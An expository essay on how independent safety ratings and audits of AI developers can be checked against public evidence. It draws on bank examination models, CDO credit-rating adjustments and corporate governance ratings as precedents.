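# Checking Independent Ratings and Audits of AI Developers Against Public Evidence

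## What it means to validate a rating of an AI developer

Several organisations now judge how safely companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI build their most capable AI systems. Some publish letter grades, some test the systems before release, and some audit the companies. Any such judgment by a body other than the developer is an external assessment. Validating one means checking it against evidence the assessor did not supply, much as economists check credit ratings against later defaults.

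In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's scorecard based on grades from seven experts, gave Anthropic a C+, the highest grade among nine companies. Evidence could count against this grade in different ways. Seven other experts might read the same file and give the company a B. An employee might leak documents showing that the company ignores its own published policy. Two years later, the company might have a worse accident than a rival that got a D. None of this would be conclusive, because a careful company can have bad luck and the second panel could be the one that erred.

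Validating a rating can mean checking whether raters agree with each other, whether an outsider could have predicted the rating from public data, or whether the rating predicts what happens later. People often confuse these checks, but a rating can pass any one of them and fail the other two.

### Who does the assessing

Most outside assessors see only public information. A rating that rests mainly on such information is a public-evidence rating. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scores the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one, using only public information. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. SaferAI published its reasons for each score so that outsiders could repeat the exercise. The Future of Life Institute's index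 comes close to being a public-evidence rating, though its panel also had the companies' answers to a survey.

Other assessors get access to the models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this testing found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers decide who gets this kind of access and in what form.

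Auditors work under a contract or a law and check a company against a standard or its own claims. The clearest legal example is an Illinois act, signed on July 6, 2026, that covers developers of advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From 2028, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year. In September 2026, California set registration and independence rules for AI auditors but did not require companies to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Companies can also volunteer for audits. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four "AI Assurance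 Levels", which rise as the auditor takes less on trust.

Testers with special access and auditors both produce private-access assessments, which use information or system access that the public does not have.

### What outsiders can see

Anyone who wants to check these judgments from outside has to work with indicators, meaning single observable items that a rater can score, such as whether a company has published a safety framework. For AI developers the public stock is roughly this:

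- Published policies, chiefly the safety frameworks. They record promises. The Future of Life Institute itself concluded in 2026 that the gap between leaders' messaging and commercial conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".
- Model reports, often called system cards, which developers issue with a new model. Brundage and colleagues found that these often leave out the methods behind outside tests and sometimes do not name the tester.
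- Benchmark results on public models. Anyone with an account can run these again, which is a large advantage, but they reach only the released product and not a model that a company uses internally.
- Incident databases. The AI Incident Database logs reported harms involving AI of every sort. When Brundage and colleagues went through its latest 300 entries they met self-driving cars, which have nothing to do with general-purpose models, and invented citations in a machine learning textbook.
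- Court cases, which can force internal documents into the open, though years late and only where somebody had a reason to sue.
- Regulatory filings. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the idea behind California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53: companies disclose evidence about their risks, and government bodies verify it.

Filings may be a poor source for checking ratings. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but it exempts those reports from freedom-of-information requests. From 2029, the public will get an annual summary, but its information will be "anonymized and aggregated", so nobody can use it to check a particular company's grade.

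### The vocabulary of checking

Psychologists and other social scientists have long had to justify scores for things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or job performance, and their terms apply to AI ratings with little change.

Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same thing give the same result. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of measurements of an adult's height that differ by several inches from one day to the next, which would be unreliable. It also retells the case of an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. AI ratings can be much more reliable. Two scorers working separately on *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades what developers disclose, agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 scores. A raw percentage overstates reliability,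 since two people tossing coins over yes-or-no items would agree half the time, so careful studies use statistics that subtract the agreement due to chance. Even a highly reliable score can be wrong, because two scorers with the same rubric can make the same mistake.

Convergent validity is agreement between different measures meant to capture the same thing, as when a cheap kitchen thermometer matches a good one in the same pan. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. For example, two scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending will tend to agree if both rely on arrest records, whether or not arrests track crimes. Similarly, AI scorecards that all rely on the same dozen safety frameworks will tend to agree, whether or not those frameworks reflect what developers do.

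Predictive validity is how well a rating forecasts later outcomes. An outcome is an event or measurement that a good rating ought to predict. An entrance exam has predictive validity if students with high marks later do better in the course. For a bank rating, the obvious outcome is whether the bank fails. For a rating of an AI developer, the most important outcomes are catastrophes, and nobody wants to wait for enough of them to test the rating.

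When researchers cannot measure something directly, they use a proxy, something they can measure in its place. Some American health programmes, for example, use the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needs. Jacobs and Wallach explain that patients who struggle to see a doctor run up smaller bills than equally sick patients who do not, so they appear healthier by this measure. Counting incidents at AI companies can lead to the same error. A company that looks hard for problems and publishes what it finds will have more recorded incidents than one that does neither, so a naive count would make the more careful company look more dangerous.

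Criterion contamination occurs when someone tests a rating against an outcome that helped produce the rating or that the rating has influenced. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from a society of workplace psychologists, gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions. The supervisor's rating will seem to confirm the test, but knowing the score may have influenced it. The same problem can affect AI ratings. The Future of Life Institute's panel had news articles in its evidence file, and reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anyone who later tests the July 2026 grades against a list of controversies that includes Minab will find a match, but that match won't be evidence that the grades are accurate. The index closed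 its evidence on June 3, 2026, so only later events make a fair test. Even then, whoever compiles the list of events should not know the grades.

### Four things that go into a rating

A simple model shows what a check against public data can and cannot establish. Write a rating as a sum:

rating = what public data show + what private evidence shows + the rater's bias + noise

The public part of a rating is the grade that a fair and competent reader would give on open material alone. The private part is the correction, up or down, that the rater's non-public evidence justifies, and it is zero for a rater who has none. Bias is the error that would persist if the rater did the rating again, and noise is the error that would change. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using AI models as judges, makes the same distinction between systematic and random error.

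Averaging several raters' grades reduces noise but not a bias they share. If *k* raters grade independently with noise of similar size, the noise in their average is typically smaller than one rater's by a factor of √*k*, or about 2.6 for seven reviewers. The remaining noise can still change a letter grade. Anthropic's average was 2.66 and a B- starts at 2.7, so one reviewer marking a notch higher throughout would have been about enough to raise the grade to a B-. If all seven reviewers give too much credit for well-written policies, their average will be stable and precise but too high.

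A bias that affects every company equally, such as marking each one half a grade too harshly, makes the grades wrong but leaves the ranking right. A halo effect, in which a panel likes one company and so marks up everything it does, makes the ranking wrong too and is much harder to spot.

The nearest precedent for breaking down a rating this way comes from bank supervision. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) divide the confidential ratings that US examiners give to banks into public information, private supervisory information and the examiner's judgment in weighing the two. Their slides report that public information explains about 70% of the variation in ratings. They estimate this with a statistical rating model, an equation fitted to past cases that predicts a rater's verdict from public data. The residual, which is the gap between the actual and predicted ratings, combines private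 information, bias and noise.

### Why agreement with public data is ambiguous

The tempting check on an AI rating is to see whether it fits the public record. Take an invented company whose public documents merit a 2.3, a C+, but whose internal records show that staff routinely skip the safety tests the documents describe. Anyone who saw those records and weighed them properly would take off 0.6. Three raters grade it:

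| Rater | Public data | Private evidence | Bias | Noise | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the website and nothing else | 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Sees the records, goes easy on the company | 2.3 | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Sees the records, marks honestly | 2.3 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |

If we judge ratings by how well they agree with public data, a rater who only repeats that data gets a perfect score, and so does one who finds a problem missing from the data and covers it up. An honest auditor who reports the problem looks like the outlier, even though only that auditor's work was worth paying for.

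Agreement can also be innocent. If the internal records support the public documents, an honest auditor will also arrive at 2.3, and that confirmation is valuable because nobody outside could have supplied it. But the published number is the same in all these cases. Jacobs and Wallach quote an old dilemma about new measures: people are sceptical of one that differs from the established measure, and one that captures exactly the same thing "is probably unnecessary".

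Comparing a rating with public evidence is still useful. When a rating uses almost no private information, a large departure from what the public record supports must come from bias, noise, or a fault in the model of the record, and the rater should explain it. When assessors had private access, the departure could instead reflect what they learned from it, which is the purpose of such an assessment. Public data alone can't show which explanation is right.

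Later outcomes can help show what the residual contains. If it is only bias and noise, it should not predict those outcomes. If it contains real private knowledge, companies that an assessor rated below the public prediction should go on to have more trouble than the public data implied. Testers call this incremental validity, the predictive power a measure adds to predictors already in use. An experiment could provide evidence sooner. *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (2026), which proposes a way to rate software companies, suggests scoring each company first from public information and then again with internal evidence, to see which scores change. Nobody has yet run that test on the proposed ratings. It would also be incomplete, because access gives assessors knowledge but also makes them dependent on the company that grants it, and either could change a score.

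### Two separate problems with private information

Secrecy causes two difficulties for an outsider, and they call for different remedies.

One problem is that the assessor may know more than the outsider. A verdict that looks odd against the public record may be correct, so the outsider can't conclude from that record alone that it is an error. Bank examinations are an encouraging precedent. In *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices*, DeYoung and colleagues (2001) found that government examinations of large banks produced new information that the prices of the banks' debt did not immediately reflect. Waiting partly solves this problem if the outcomes eventually become public.

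Outsiders also cannot see whether the assessor used the information well. An auditor may have had every document and read only a few, or read them all and softened the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Adan and colleagues add that, even without censorship, evaluators who depend on a company for access have a reason to avoid findings that might lead it to refuse them access next time.

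Waiting for outcomes is a weak remedy here, because a careless audit of a sound company looks fine as long as nothing goes wrong. An effective check would be to have a second qualified person with the same access redo part of the audit. The Illinois act does not provide for that. It lets the auditor see unredacted material and requires the developer to publish a summary and the auditor's report, but the developer chooses the redactions, within limits the act sets. The auditor's working papers, if they reach the state, are exempt from public records requests.

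## Bank examinations and credit ratings predicted from public data

Since the 1980s, US bank supervisors have used banks' published accounts to predict what their own examiners will find on the next visit. Because supervisors have both the accounts and the examiners' findings, they can measure how much of an assessment based on private access an outsider could have predicted, and whether the rest was useful.

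### The examiners' rating and the public reports

Most US banks get a full examination every 12 months, and small, well-capitalised ones every 18. Examiners review internal records, test the bank's controls and interview its managers. They grade the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also give an overall grade, called CAMELS after the initials of the six, which is a separate judgment and not an average. Supervisors added the S in 1997, so older papers write CAMEL.

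The most important cutoff is between ratings of 2 and 3. Banks rated 1 or 2 count as safe and sound, and nearly 94% of US banks were in that group in March 2000, according to *Could a CAMELS Downgrade Model Improve Off-Site Surveillance?* (Gilbert, Meyer and Vaughan, 2002). Banks rated 3 or worse are examined more often, pay more for deposit insurance and may face legal limits on their business. Only a bank's senior managers and the relevant supervisors know its rating, and supervisors do not release it even after a delay, according to *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations* (Hirtle and Lopez, 1999).

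The public data in this comparison come from the Call Report, a quarterly return in which each bank reports its balance sheet, income and problem loans. Banks must file it on a standard form, and most of the contents are public. An outsider can see from it how many loans are overdue, but not whether the people approving new loans are careless.

### From a balance sheet to a predicted rating

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted a statistical rating model called SCOR (Statistical CAMELS Off-site Rating) in 1999. *The SCOR System of Off-Site Monitoring* (Collier, Forbush and colleagues, 2003), written by FDIC staff, describes how it works.

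The inputs are twelve figures from the Call Report, each as a percentage of the bank's total assets. They include equity (the cushion that absorbs losses), pre-tax income, reserves against bad loans, easily sold assets, and several measures of troubled loans, from those a month overdue to those written off. The FDIC chose them after reading research on bank failures and talking to examiners, because a blind search through enough data will find something that matches poor ratings by chance. Collier and colleagues give left-handed tellers as an example of a chance match.

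They also removed bank dividends, which an earlier version had included as a variable. Supervisors often restrict dividends at banks they already consider troubled, so a low dividend partly reflects the examiners' previous judgment. The rating therefore affects the data used to predict it, a problem related to criterion contamination.

The FDIC's staff then fit an equation to recent data. To forecast from the June 2003 reports, they match the June 2002 reports with the ratings that examiners gave between July 2002 and June 2003, find the weights that best predict those ratings, and apply them to the June 2003 figures. They repeat this every quarter, so if examiners become stricter about lending standards, the weights reflect the change after about a year.

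The equation is an ordered logit, a standard method for outcomes that come in ranked steps. It multiplies each of the bank's ratios by its weight and adds up the results to get a single risk score, z, with higher scores for weaker banks. Four cut-offs, t_1 to t_4, divide the scale into five ratings. Since the ratios never settle the matter, the model gives a probability for each rating:

P(rating at or below k) = L(t_k − z), where L(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

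L is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It is one half when the bank's score equals the cut-off and rises towards 1 as the score falls further below it. Fitting the model means choosing the weights and cut-offs that make the examiners' actual ratings as probable as possible.

Here is an illustrative bank with invented numbers. Its score z is 1.2, and the cut-offs are 0, 2, 3.5 and 5.

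| Rating | Chance of this rating or a better one | Chance of exactly this rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L(−1.2) = 23% | 23% |
| 2 | L(0.8) = 69% | 46% |
| 3 | L(2.3) = 91% | 22% |
| 4 | L(3.8) = 98% | 7% |
| 5 | 100% | 2% |

Each figure in the last column is the difference between two neighbouring rows of the middle column. If examiners last gave this bank a 2, its chance of getting a 3 or worse next time is 100% − 69% = 31%. If its loans deteriorated and the score rose to 2.2, the chance would be 55%.

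The FDIC flags any bank whose chance of a downgrade is 35% or more, and the official responsible for that bank must then review it. The illustrative bank, at 31%, is not flagged, but it would have been in 1999, when the threshold was 30%. The FDIC raised the threshold because, by 2001, the economy was weakening and the old one was producing too many reviews. The threshold therefore depends on available staff time rather than on how much risk the FDIC considers acceptable.

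SCOR also gives an expected rating, the average of the five ratings weighted by their probabilities, which is 2.2 for the illustrative bank. To explain a poor result, the staff compare the bank with a typical 2-rated bank, multiply the gap in each ratio by its weight, and express each result as a share of the total gap. In Collier and colleagues' hypothetical case, low income accounts for 29% of the gap and loans that no longer accrue interest for 28%. Examiners had found the FDIC's previous system hard to interpret because it could flag a bank as weak without making the reason clear.

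The Federal Reserve's equivalent is SEER, the System for Estimating Examination Ratings, which has two models. The rating model estimates the CAMELS grade that examiners would give the bank today. According to Jagtiani, Kolari and colleagues in *Early warning models for bank supervision*, it starts from about 45 variables, and a selection procedure keeps the useful ones each quarter. It uses a multinomial logit, which fits separate weights for the different ratings instead of one score with cut-offs. Like SCOR, it outputs a probability for each rating and an expected rating. The risk rank model estimates the chance that a bank will fail or come close to running out of capital within two years.

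SEER's rating model also includes the bank's last CAMELS rating, so its predictions already reflect some of what examiners saw in private. The FDIC left the old rating out of its model, SCOR. Its examiners distrusted a model that would mostly forecast no change, and in tests the old rating made forecasts of downgrades very slightly worse. Collier and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a bank's current rating is the best single predictor of its next one. Because SCOR omits the old rating, it is the better baseline for measuring what private access adds.

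### How often the predictions come true

Collier and colleagues tested SCOR on 126,505 examinations from 1986 to 2002, using reports from four to six months before each one. The model did much better in the first seven years, which included a banking crisis, than in the calmer decade that followed. The totals below are sums of their yearly counts.

| | 1986–1992 | 1993–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 51,587 | 74,918 |
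| Downgrades from 1 or 2 to 3 or worse | 5,045 | 2,117 |
| Banks flagged | 7,255 | 1,367 |
| Flagged and then downgraded | 2,858 | 338 |
| Share of downgrades flagged in advance | 57% | 16% |
| Share of flags followed by a downgrade | 39% | 25% |

Over the whole period, SCOR missed 55% of downgrades, and 63% of its flags were false alarms. Its overall accuracy was still 93% because few banks were downgraded, but never flagging any bank would have been 94% accurate. This is why supervisors look at missed downgrades and false alarms separately, and anyone who reports how well a model predicts AI ratings should do the same.

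The flags were still informative. In the calm decade, a quarter of flags were followed by a downgrade, nearly nine times the rate of about 3% for all examinations. Collier and colleagues also say that officials who reviewed flagged banks almost always found noticeable weaknesses, even if these didn't justify an early examination.

SCOR was expected to do worse in good times. In a boom, examiners tend to mark banks down for loose lending standards or poor internal controls, which don't show up in the accounts until borrowers stop paying. Public data therefore work best once loans have started to go bad, and only if the data are accurate. BestBank and the First National Bank of Keystone had seriously misstated their accounts, and SCOR's ratings for both were extremely good before they failed. On-site examiners uncovered the frauds.

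SEER's early results look far better. Jagtiani and colleagues report that, on data from December 1989 to March 1992, it correctly predicted 77.5% of the 1 ratings and 79.9% of the 2 ratings. Of 262 banks that failed, 97.7% had an estimated rating of 5 and none had a 1 or a 2. But those were crisis years, the model used each bank's previous rating, and a bank about to collapse is much easier to recognise than one slipping from a 2 to a 3.

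Better statistical methods have improved these predictions only a little. Gilbert and colleagues built a model specifically to predict downgrades, and in tests on 1992 to 1998 it beat the SEER models by a small margin. Gaul, Jones and Uysal (2019), in *Forecasting High-Risk Composite CAMELS Ratings*, tried several newer methods on about 6,000 nationally chartered banks from 1984 to 2015, using eight public variables to forecast whether a bank would be rated 3, 4 or 5 within the next year. An ordinary logit, which has two possible outcomes instead of five, did about as well as the more flexible methods. It missed 27% of the banks that later received a poor rating and wrongly flagged 27% of those that didn't.

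Because most banks are healthy, a model with these error rates would flag more healthy banks than bad ones. If 50 banks out of 1,000 were heading for a poor rating, it would catch 37 of them and flag 252 healthy ones for investigation. The rates also depend on an assumption by Gaul and colleagues, which they call arbitrary, that missing a bad bank is ten times worse than investigating a good one. Just before the 2008 financial crisis, the methods missed between 45% and 65% of the banks that were about to have a poor rating. Gaul and colleagues infer that regulators were then giving poor ratings for reasons that the variables in the models did not capture.

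Adding variables can make a model's predictions worse. Jagtiani and colleagues tried to predict which banks would fall below a minimum capital level within a year. Their simplest model had two inputs, last year's capital ratio and its recent change. When they tested it on a different year, it flagged 30 of the 38 banks that fell short, with 92 false alarms among 461 sound banks. A model with 16 variables selected from a list of 42 caught fewer of the weak banks. Only 26 banks fell short in the year used to fit both models, and with so few cases, a search through 42 variables can easily turn up patterns that don't recur.

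How much of a rating public data can explain also depends on which banks are in the sample, so no single figure describes how predictable examiners are. In *Factors Affecting Regional Bank Health and Supervisory Rating*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, Duffy, Haubrich and Healy (2026) studied regional banks (those with assets of $10 billion to $100 billion) from 2008 to 2023. They related the banks' CAMELS ratings to their accounts and to unemployment, house prices and local commercial property markets. In a plain linear regression, these factors together explained about 17% of the variation in ratings. The public-data models that Hirtle and Lopez fitted to banks of all sizes in 1989 to 1995 reached 50% to 70% on a comparable but not identical measure of fit. Regional banks are also probably more alike than banks in general, which leaves less for the accounts to explain.

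In the Cleveland paper, banks with more capital relative to their assets tended to get worse ratings, although capital protects a bank from losses and two earlier studies of wider samples found the opposite. Duffy and colleagues suggest that badly run banks may hold extra capital to make up for other weaknesses. If so, high capital, a public indicator of safety, was partly a sign of trouble. They also found that the management grade influences the overall rating more than any other component, and management is the component described least directly in a bank's accounts.

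### The residual test

To find out whether the residual contains private knowledge or only bias and noise, researchers fit a second equation across many banks:

later outcome = a + b × (predicted rating) + c × (residual) + error

The outcome might be whether the bank fails, or how much it loses on its loans over the next two years. High numbers on the CAMELS scale are bad, so a positive residual means the examiners were tougher than the public data implied. If they had good reasons, c will be positive for bad outcomes like these. If c is close to zero, the examiners' departures from the public data were mostly bias or noise, and if c is negative, the departures were in the wrong direction.

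The size of c is informative too. Suppose that a point of private evidence forecasts losses just as well as a point of public evidence. If the residual is a mixture of private information and unrelated noise, the noise dilutes the estimate in proportion:

c = b × (variance of private information) / (variance of private information + variance of noise)

If b is 1 and c is 0.5, about half the variation in the residual is information. This is a rough guide because the assumption of equal strength is hard to check.

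A positive c does not prove that access made the difference. The residual measures how far a rating is from one model's prediction, and that model omits plenty of public information. Examiners who read the newspapers could produce a positive c without opening a loan file. Ratings also change the outcomes they are supposed to predict. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Noise*, found that tougher examiners cause banks to raise capital and cut lending for years. A harsh rating that saves a bank will therefore look like a mistake if the outcome is failure, but it will look accurate if the outcome is slower lending, because the rating caused the slowdown.

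Agarwal and colleagues' findings moderately favour the examiners. Ratings that include examiners' discretion predict a bank's later deterioration better than a simple model of the hard data does. However, machine-learning models were more accurate than the ratings at narrowly defined forecasts, and beyond a certain point discretion added only noise. Limiting but not eliminating the weight examiners could put on their subjective judgments made the ratings more accurate and reduced disagreement between examiners.

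### How long an examination stays useful

Gilbert and colleagues count 58 bank failures from 1993 to 1998, and 53 of the banks had a CAMELS rating of 3, 4 or 5 at least a year beforehand. In 1993 about 7% of the banks rated 5 failed, compared with 0.03% of those rated 2. The rating as a whole therefore predicts failure, but public accounts might have given the same warning, as SEER's results for failing banks suggest.

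Hirtle and Lopez measured how much private information from a bank's previous examination adds to public data when predicting its current rating. Using about 49,000 full examinations from 1989 to 1995, they fitted two ordered logits for each year. One used Call Report data and a few background facts such as the bank's region, and the other added the bank's previous rating. Both models had up-to-date public figures, so Hirtle and Lopez attributed any improvement from the previous rating to private information gathered at the last examination.

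They then tested each model on the following year's examinations. The penalty for each prediction was the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual rating, so a lower average penalty meant better predictions. For the illustrative bank above, the penalty would be 0.78 if it got a 2, to which the model gave 46%, and 2.67 if it got a 4.

A bank's previous examination rating improved the forecasts for six to twelve quarters after the examination. For banks already rated 3 or worse, it stopped helping after three to six quarters, presumably because troubled banks change faster. Among banks examined in 1990 whose previous rating was no more than six quarters old, adding that rating raised the share of correct forecasts from 67% to 75%. When the previous rating was older, the models with and without it were both right only about 40% of the time. In most years,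 adding a rating more than three years old made the forecasts worse.

This study uses the examiners' next rating as its outcome, rather than anything that happened to the bank. If examiners tend to repeat their predecessors' verdicts, or are always hard on a certain kind of bank, the old rating will help predict the new one even if it contains no information about the bank's health. The study is therefore better evidence of how quickly the examiners' information goes out of date than of how good it was to begin with.

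*Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 2000) tested assessments of large bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, against later changes in the companies' performance, which examiners don't control. Supervisors generally predicted those changes less accurately than either the stock market or the bond market, except when their assessment came from a recent on-site inspection. Supervisors and bond rating agencies each had information that would have improved the other's forecasts, which fits DeYoung and colleagues' finding that examinations produced news not yet in bond prices.

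Timing may explain part of the examiners' disadvantage, because a share price changes every day while a rating stays the same until the next examination. Jagtiani and colleagues cite a similar result from Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther's study of bank failures, in which ratings matched or beat a public-data model only if the examination had taken place within the last quarter or two. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so an assessment based on private access could become outdated at least as quickly.

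### When an agency overruled its own model

Credit rating agencies are a case where the residual pointed the wrong way. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of loans, bonds or mortgage securities that investors finance by buying debt in layers. Losses hit the bottom layer first, and the top layer loses money only if a large part of the pool defaults. Before the 2008 crisis, the agencies had to decide how much of each deal deserved their highest grade, AAA. Suppose an agency allowed AAA debt a 0.08% chance of default over seven years, and its model estimated a 0.08% chance that the pool would lose more than 30% of its value in that time. The model would then support AAA for 70% of the deal. A committee made the final decision and could depart from the model.

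Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained data from one of the three major agencies on 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. The data included the output of the agency's model, so they could measure each departure from the model directly, without having to infer how it worked. They also built a simple simulation, and its results had a correlation of 0.82 with the agency's, so the agency's model was fairly conventional.

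On average, the model supported an AAA rating for 63.4% of a deal, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5%. The agency's adjustments were upward in 84% of cases, and they were largest for the deals with the smallest AAA shares under the model. In the lowest fifth of deals by that measure, the average AAA share rose from 42.6% to 69.4%. In the highest fifth, the agency changed almost nothing, and the average share ended up at 85.3%. As a result, very different deals had AAA layers of similar size.

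The agencies said they also considered factors the model left out, such as the experience of the CDO's manager, insurance, and back-up sources of cash. Griffin and Tang found that these factors explained almost none of the differences. The strongest predictor of a large upward adjustment was a low result from the model.

By the end of July 2009, only 36.9% of the AAA ratings in the sample were intact. Griffin and Tang used an ordered logit to relate the severity of the downgrades to the size of the original adjustment. They found that larger upward adjustments preceded worse downgrades, even after controlling for the type of CDO and the year of issue. A one-unit increase in the adjustment, equal to 100% of the deal, multiplied the estimated odds of a worse downgrade by between 6.8 and 25.6, depending on the other variables in the equation. For the average adjustment of 12.1 percentage points,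 the same estimates imply odds about 26% to 48% higher than with no adjustment.

If the committee had held favourable private information, the opposite pattern would have appeared, with the adjusted deals holding up better than the model implied. However, downgrades are imperfect evidence because the agency itself decides them. If it went back to its model once the crisis began, it would have downgraded the most generously adjusted deals furthest even if they lost no more than others. Even then, the adjustments carried no lasting information, but investor losses would be a better measure of how the deals performed.

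Griffin and Tang found another discrepancy without using data on outcomes. The agency published the maximum default probability it allowed for each rating. They compared this with the probability it had used for each deal and found that, until April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA notes met only the agency's standard for AA. Given both problems, Griffin and Tang (2012) conclude in the published version of their paper that the average AAA layer had only enough protection for a BBB, which is near the bottom of investment grade. Outsiders can run this kind of check on any rater that publishes both its rules and its inputs, and can do so before a disaster happens.

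A bank can't refuse its examination, but if a CDO's underwriter (the bank arranging the sale) and a rating agency failed to agree, the underwriter could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. A CDO often could not go on sale without particular ratings. Underwriters also had free access to the agencies' software, so they usually knew the model's result before they asked for a rating. Griffin and Tang don't prove that commercial pressure caused the adjustments, but it is the most obvious possible cause. An AI developer that chooses its own evaluators has similar leverage over them.

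### What made these tests possible

Bank researchers have many cases. Gaul and colleagues had 315,771 quarterly observations, enough to fit a model on some years, test it on others, and see its predictions get worse before a crisis. Call Reports also use the same definitions everywhere, so a loan 90 days overdue counts the same in Ohio as in Texas.

Examiners, who have private access to the banks, help keep these public reports accurate. Collier and colleagues note that banks almost always revise the last Call Report they filed before an examination. A model that predicts ratings from public data would therefore probably get worse if supervisors relied on it and stopped visiting banks.

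Bank failures are an objective outcome for models to predict, but they became rare after the early 1990s. The Federal Reserve had so few to work with that it stopped updating SEER's risk rank model and kept the weights it had estimated on data ending in 1991. Researchers turned to predicting downgrades, which are much more common but depend on the examiners' own judgment.

Nearly all the studies of CAMELS above had authors on the staff of a bank supervisor, because the ratings are secret and outsiders can download the Call Reports but have no ratings to compare with them. The grades on AI scorecards are public, but developers file nothing as uniform as a Call Report, and there are only about a dozen developers. SCOR has twelve weights and four cut-offs to estimate, and an equation with that many free numbers could match a dozen companies' grades perfectly and still be useless for predicting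 the next company's grade.

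## Governance and sustainability ratings tested against company outcomes

Raters of AI developers judge conduct, and no single event shows which of them was right, as a bank's failure or survival does for bank raters. The closest precedent is ratings of how companies are run and how they treat the environment, their workers and the public. Investors have bought such ratings since the 1980s, and researchers have compared several of them with what the companies later did.

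### What the raters claim to measure

Corporate governance is the arrangements that let shareholders keep managers in check, such as independent directors and rules about takeovers. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed in the early 2000s, several firms built businesses on rating it. The largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), claimed more than 1,700 institutional clients and suggested that its ratings could have helped investors avoid the losses at both companies. A rival, GovernanceMetrics International (GMI), said well-governed companies earn superior returns over time. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) collected such claims and tested them.

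Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings are broader than credit ratings. A rater scores each company on dozens or hundreds of indicators, from water use to lobbying, and combines the scores into one number. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) describes three other differences. Credit raters all try to predict default, while ESG raters must first decide what good performance is. Financial accounts follow mature standards, but much ESG disclosure is voluntary and inconsistent. And the investors who use ESG ratings pay for them, so a company can't shop for a lenient rater as CDO underwriters could. Much the same is true of AI scorecards, except that nonprofits publish them.

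### Governance ratings and later trouble

Daines and colleagues studied four ratings of US companies as of December 31, 2005. ISS computed its Corporate Governance Quotient (CGQ) from about 64 variables, weighted by their past correlation with risk and performance. GMI scored hundreds of items as yes, no or not disclosed. Analysts at The Corporate Library (TCL) gave letter grades based on their own judgment rather than checklists. Unlike the other three, Audit Integrity's rating, AGR, came mainly from a statistical search of company accounts for patterns associated with fraud.

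The ratings barely agreed. The correlation between CGQ and GMI was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The correlation for each of the other five pairs was below 0.08.

The outcomes included restatements (corrections to accounts a company has already published), shareholder class-action lawsuits, profits relative to assets, and share returns beyond what standard risk factors explain. Daines and colleagues generally ran each test with and without other predictors of the outcome, such as company size. In the table, "yes" means companies with better ratings had significantly better outcomes.

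| Rating | Fewer restatements | Fewer lawsuits | Higher profits | Higher share returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGQ | No | No | No | No |
| GMI | Yes | Only with other predictors | No | No |
| TCL | No | Only without other predictors | Only if the test ignores the previous year's profits | Weakly |
| AGR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these results depend on the sample. CGQ did predict restatements among the companies that all four firms rated. The results for a fifth outcome, market value relative to assets, varied so much with the details of the test that Daines and colleagues saw no systematic relationship.

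Even when a rating did predict an outcome, it was often not very useful. GMI seemed the best predictor of restatements, so Daines and colleagues calculated how much it would help someone identify them. Of 1,489 companies, 108 restated their accounts. A model based on ordinary financial data flagged 98 companies and was right about 11. With GMI added, it flagged 240 and was right about 28. It caught more restatements mainly because it flagged more companies, and the share of flags that were correct barely changed, from 11% to 12%.

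AGR did somewhat better on lawsuits. Adding it to the model raised the number of sued companies correctly flagged from 34 to 43, out of 191, but also added 28 false alarms. That is a good trade for an investor who loses more than about three times as much from a missed lawsuit as from a false alarm. Daines and colleagues fitted and tested the model on the same companies, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

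Restatements are also an imperfect outcome measure. Somebody has to notice an error before the company can correct it, so a restatement implies that at least some controls are working. Incident counts for AI developers have the same weakness.

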